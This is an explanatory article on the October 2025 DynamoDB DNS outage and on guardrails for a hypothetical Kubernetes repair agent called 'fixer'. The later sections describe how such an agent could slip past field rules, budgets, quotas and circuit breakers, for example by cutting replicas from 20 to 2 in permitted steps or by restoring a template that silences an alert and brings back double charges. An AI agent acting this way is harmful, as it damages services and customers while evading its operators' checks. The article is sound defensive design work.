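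## The DynamoDB outage of October 2025: permitted writes that did harm together

Field rules and most gateway rules check one change at a time. In October 2025, a series of changes that would each have passed such a check made DynamoDB, an AWS database service, unreachable in the Northern Virginia region for almost three hours. The agents that made these changes were conventional programs, not language models.

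### How the endpoint lost its addresses

A program that uses DynamoDB first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automation that keeps these addresses up to date. A planner monitors the load balancers, which spread requests over many servers, and regularly writes a new plan listing which load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. Three workers, called enactors, apply the plans through Route 53, AWS's DNS service. They run independently in separate locations, so updates continue if one fails.

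Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained the details in a conference talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each plan has its own set of DNS records, and the public name points to the active set. To install a plan, an enactor builds a new set and points the name to it. Old sets accumulate, so after installing a plan, the enactor deletes sets much older than the one it just installed.

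With the plan numbers that Howard made up for illustration, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the active plan. It then repeatedly fails to get the lock that lets one enactor at a time update an endpoint, and waits longer after each failure.
2. The planner keeps producing plans, and the other enactors install them. Enactor B finishes installing plan 145 and starts its clean-up.
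3. Enactor A finally gets the lock and installs plan 110 over the newer plan.
4. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The public name now leads to no addresses.

Enactor A's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time Enactor A wrote. The lock did not help because it controlled which enactor could write, not which plan that enactor could install.

The enactors should then have installed the next plan and ended the outage. But each update had to save a rollback record pointing to the previously active plan. Because that plan no longer existed and the code could not handle its absence, every later update failed. Many of the team's recovery tools also relied on a working enactor.

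| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, 19 October | The endpoint loses its addresses |
| 12:38 AM, 20 October | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the DNS records |
| 2:40 AM | The last cached empty answers expire, and customers can connect again |
| 1:50 PM | New virtual machines start normally again |
| 2:20 PM | AWS's stated end of the event |

The effects lasted longer than the fault because other AWS services depend on DynamoDB. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, but customers could not reliably start new ones, and some could not sign in to the AWS console. The broadcaster DW listed Amazon's shopping site, Prime Video and Alexa among the services affected. The technology company Ookla counted more than 17 million user reports worldwide, which made this the most disruptive outage of the year, according to TechRadar's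 *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025).

### Which checks could have stopped it

The enactors routinely moved the pointer and deleted old plans, so they needed permission to do both. Howard said that Route 53 behaved normally throughout. Removing either permission would have prevented the outage, but only by disabling the automation.

| Check | What it has to read | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
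| Every write must contain an address | The write | None, because neither write was an empty record |
| A clean-up may delete at most ten plans | A count of deletions | None, because one deletion was enough |
| A new plan must be newer than the active one at the moment of writing | The write and the stored pointer | Refuses plan 110 |
| No clean-up may delete the active plan | The plan and the pointer to it | Refuses the deletion |
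| Deleted plans remain usable for an hour | The time of deletion | The endpoint keeps its old addresses until the next update |

On Howard's account, a rule against empty records would not have blocked either action. Enactor A wrote a pointer to a plan that still existed, and enactor B deleted a plan that was old enough to delete. The endpoint became empty only because both happened.

A field rule could have rejected the old plan if it had access to the stored pointer. In Kubernetes, the rule would be `object.spec.plan > oldObject.spec.plan`, and the API server would compare the new value with the one it was about to replace. This rule would also block a deliberate return to an earlier plan, so operators would need a separate way to roll back. Protecting the active plan from deletion is harder because the check has to read the pointer while evaluating a write to another object, which an admission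 policy in CEL cannot do.

Route 53 lets clients make a write conditional. It applies all the changes in a request or none, and a client that deletes a record must state the record's existing values, according to AWS's *ChangeResourceRecordSets*. The enactors already used this for their lock. Each request began by deleting and recreating a text record containing the lock holder's name, so the whole request failed if another enactor had taken the lock. A second text record could have held the number of the active plan. A request from an enactor that expected to replace plan 109 would then have failed if the record already contained 145.

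Demirbas modelled the race in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), using TLA+, a language for describing every state a system can reach. The model's rule, `NeverDeleteActive`, requires that the active plan is never marked as deleted. No race could occur when an enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted step, but the model violated the rule when these were three separate steps, because another enactor could act between them.

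AWS built its own formal model after the outage and found that the original design was correct. Later code changes had introduced the race, so a model made at design time would not have caught it, as Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out. Similarly, an administrator's tests of an agent's permissions and field rules would not catch problems introduced by later changes to the agent's tools.

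Computer Enhance's *dynamodb dont leave me hanging* argues that the race only exposed a deeper fault and did not cause the outage. It says the enactors would have stopped in the same way if a person had accidentally deleted the active plan. This convincingly explains why the outage lasted so long, and Howard agreed that AWS would otherwise have recovered very quickly. But the race still caused the endpoint to lose its addresses. AWS lacked both a protection to prevent the harmful combination of writes and a separate one to recover from it.

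### Writing only if nothing has changed

Kubernetes has a built-in version condition. Every stored object has a `resourceVersion`, which changes with each write. If a client tries to replace an object but specifies an outdated version, the server refuses with status code 409, according to the Kubernetes documentation. This is called optimistic concurrency, because clients do not lock the object and have to start again only if somebody else has changed it.

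Suppose `fixer` reads that `checkout` has 6 replicas and decides to scale it to 8. Meanwhile, an engineer raises the count to 16 for a sale. The agent's request then halves the capacity instead of increasing it, and the field rules accept this because 8 is exactly half of 16. A version condition prevents the mistake:

```text
PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments/checkout/scale
{"metadata": {"resourceVersion": "4100"}, "spec": {"replicas": 8}}
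```

If the engineer's write has moved the object to version 4101, the server refuses the patch. But a patch without a version is also valid, and Kubernetes applies it to whatever version is current. The shop should therefore make the agent's scaling tool send the version it read. After a refusal, the agent has to reconsider the number, because the version check achieves nothing if the tool only fetches the new version and resends 8.

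A version condition covers only one object, and Kubernetes has no transaction that changes several objects together. A client therefore cannot make the deletion of a plan depend on a pointer in another object staying unchanged. Finalizers, which are entries on an object that delay its removal, can partly fill this gap. A delete request only marks the object, and Kubernetes removes it after the last finalizer is gone. A controller could keep a finalizer on each plan in use and remove the finalizer once nothing points to the plan. The controller would need to be correct, and it could have a race condition of its own.

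### From 20 replicas to 2 in four writes

Version conditions also don't stop a single agent from making a series of harmful writes, because its information is always current. The rules for `fixer` let it cut the replica count by at most half in one write, and never below 2. Starting from 20, it can still write 10, 5, 3 and 2. Every write passes because each number is at least half the previous one, and the application loses 90% of its capacity within seconds.

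In general, going from n replicas to 2 takes the logarithm of n/2 to base 2, rounded up:

```text
writes = ⌈log₂(n / 2)⌉

n = 20     4 writes
n = 100    6 writes
n = 1000   9 writes
```

A large application is therefore hardly safer than a small one. A stricter rule, such as a reduction of at most 10% per write, would lengthen the sequence but still let the agent go from 20 replicas to 9 in ten writes. The agent would have to stop there only because a tenth of 9 is less than one replica. The shop needs a limit on change over time.

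Podala Narasimha proposes a mutation budget, which caps the number of changes an agent may make in a time window. Whether it works depends on how the window is measured. If the shop allows two reductions per hour and resets the count on the hour, `fixer` can write 10 at 12:58, 5 at 12:59, 3 at 1:00 and 2 at 1:01, and the whole collapse takes three minutes. If the budget instead covers the previous 60 minutes, the third reduction has to wait until 1:58.

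Limiting the total change fits the risk better than limiting the number of writes. For example, the shop could forbid `fixer` to cut the number of replicas below half of the past hour's highest count. Starting from 20 replicas, `fixer` could make several small corrections but could not go below 10 in that hour. The rule should apply only to reductions, because slowing an increase during a rush of customers would also do harm.

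Either budget needs a shared record of earlier writes, and that record can have the same kind of race as the enactors. If two copies of the gateway both read that `fixer` has used one of its two changes, both may allow another. The copies can avoid this by saving the counter only if its version hasn't changed since they read it. The second save then fails with a conflict, and that copy has to read the counter again.

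AWS's load balancers needed a similar limit during the outage. An automatic system removes machines that fail health checks. On the morning of 20 October, it brought new machines into service before their network settings had reached them, so healthy machines failed their checks. The system removed them, returned them when they passed, and became overloaded. It then removed capacity from whole locations until engineers disabled the automatic failover at 9:36 AM. AWS responded by adding a "velocity control", which limits how much capacity a load balancer can remove during such a failover.

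Slower changes can also make a race less likely. According to Howard, most of DynamoDB's new plans came from capacity changes that were not urgent, and with fewer plans the race would never have come to light. His team has considered a slow route for everyday changes and a fast one for emergencies. But an emergency route that isn't in daily use may not work when someone needs it, so he did not think the choice was obvious.

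### Limits across objects

A repair agent can also spread harm over several applications without breaking the rule for any of them. If `shop` has ten Deployments with 20 replicas each and `fixer` may scale them all, it can cut the total from 200 replicas to 20. It can also do damage by scaling them up until they fill the cluster.

A ResourceQuota sets a maximum for a whole namespace. It can limit total processor time and memory, or the number of objects of one kind, such as Deployments (`count/deployments.apps`). Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* explains that if a write would exceed the quota, the server refuses it with status code 403. With a quota of 40 Pods in `shop`, three applications could not run 20 replicas each, even though 20 is within the agent's range for each application.

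The agent may not notice the refusal, because the API server accepts its new replica count and enforces the quota only later, rejecting some Pods when a controller tries to create them. The agent should therefore check how many replicas are running. The quota also sets no minimum, so it does not prevent the agent from shrinking all ten applications. An agent with enough permissions could also edit the quota itself, so Kubernetes recommends protecting it, for example with an admission policy.

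A PodDisruptionBudget is closer to a minimum. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* describes it as a limit on how many of an application's Pods may be down at once because of voluntary actions, such as emptying a machine for repair. If `checkout` has 6 replicas and its budget requires 5, a program can evict one Pod but must then wait for a replacement before evicting another. The decision depends on the current state of all six Pods, which no field rule on a single Pod could take into account.

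But the budget applies only to requests through the Eviction API. Deleting a Pod or a Deployment bypasses it, as does a rolling update to a broken image. Scaling down also bypasses it because the controller deletes the surplus Pods directly, so the budget would not stop `fixer` from going from 20 replicas to 2. Kubernetes' *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application* notes that the budget also cannot prevent hardware failures.

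Disruption budgets are useful for an agent that repairs machines. The administrator can let the agent create evictions through the `pods/eviction` subresource without letting it delete Pods. The agent then cannot empty machines faster than the applications can tolerate.

### Stopping after failed repairs

Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they require no attacker. In the paper's example, an agent makes an incident worse by repeatedly restarting an application when the fault is in a database the application depends on. Every restart is a permitted write, and the agent may stay within its hourly budget.

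A circuit breaker responds to results as well as numbers. In Podala Narasimha's design, it stops the agent and hands over to a person when repairs to the same object fail repeatedly, when a policy repeatedly blocks the agent, or when a change does not improve the signal that triggered it. The paper gives no thresholds, and they are hard to choose. New Pods need time to start, so a breaker that measures the error rate too early will stop a repair that is working. Waiting ten minutes avoids this but allows further damage in the meantime.

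Stopping an agent is safe only if the system can stay as the agent left it. When AWS's engineers turned off the DNS automation in all regions, the other regions kept their last working addresses, and customers there didn't notice the pause. Howard recommends designing systems that can freeze this way. In Northern Virginia, though, the enactors' failure had left the endpoint stuck with no addresses. A breaker for `fixer` should therefore alert an engineer and, where possible, offer the last working configuration.

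### A permitted change that is the wrong one

A limit on the size of a change can stop some mistakes that permissions allow. In February 2017, an authorised AWS engineer following an established playbook mistyped an input and removed more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. A limit on the number of servers each command could remove might have prevented this.

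A wrong diagnosis can lead to a change of ordinary size. After the DynamoDB outage, Howard's team asked Amazon Q, AWS's language-model assistant, to work out the sequence of events from the logs. It placed the first failure at 6:49:33 UTC, but the endpoint had lost its addresses at 6:48. Amazon Q had found an effect of the fault rather than its cause, though this still helped the engineers narrow their search. A repair agent with the same finding might have acted on it.

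Suppose `fixer` sees slow payments and scales `checkout` from 8 replicas to 16. The database is causing the slowdown, and the extra replicas send it more queries. The write is within the agent's permissions, field rules, quota and hourly budget, and its version is current. A circuit breaker can react only after payments have slowed further.

Even the breaker fails when a harmful change improves the signal. Suppose this week's release of the payment page fixed a bug that charged some customers twice, but made the page slower. `fixer` restores last week's approved template, which speeds up the page and closes the alert but brings back the double charges. Requiring an engineer to approve the rollback would help only if the engineer remembered why the shop had replaced that version.
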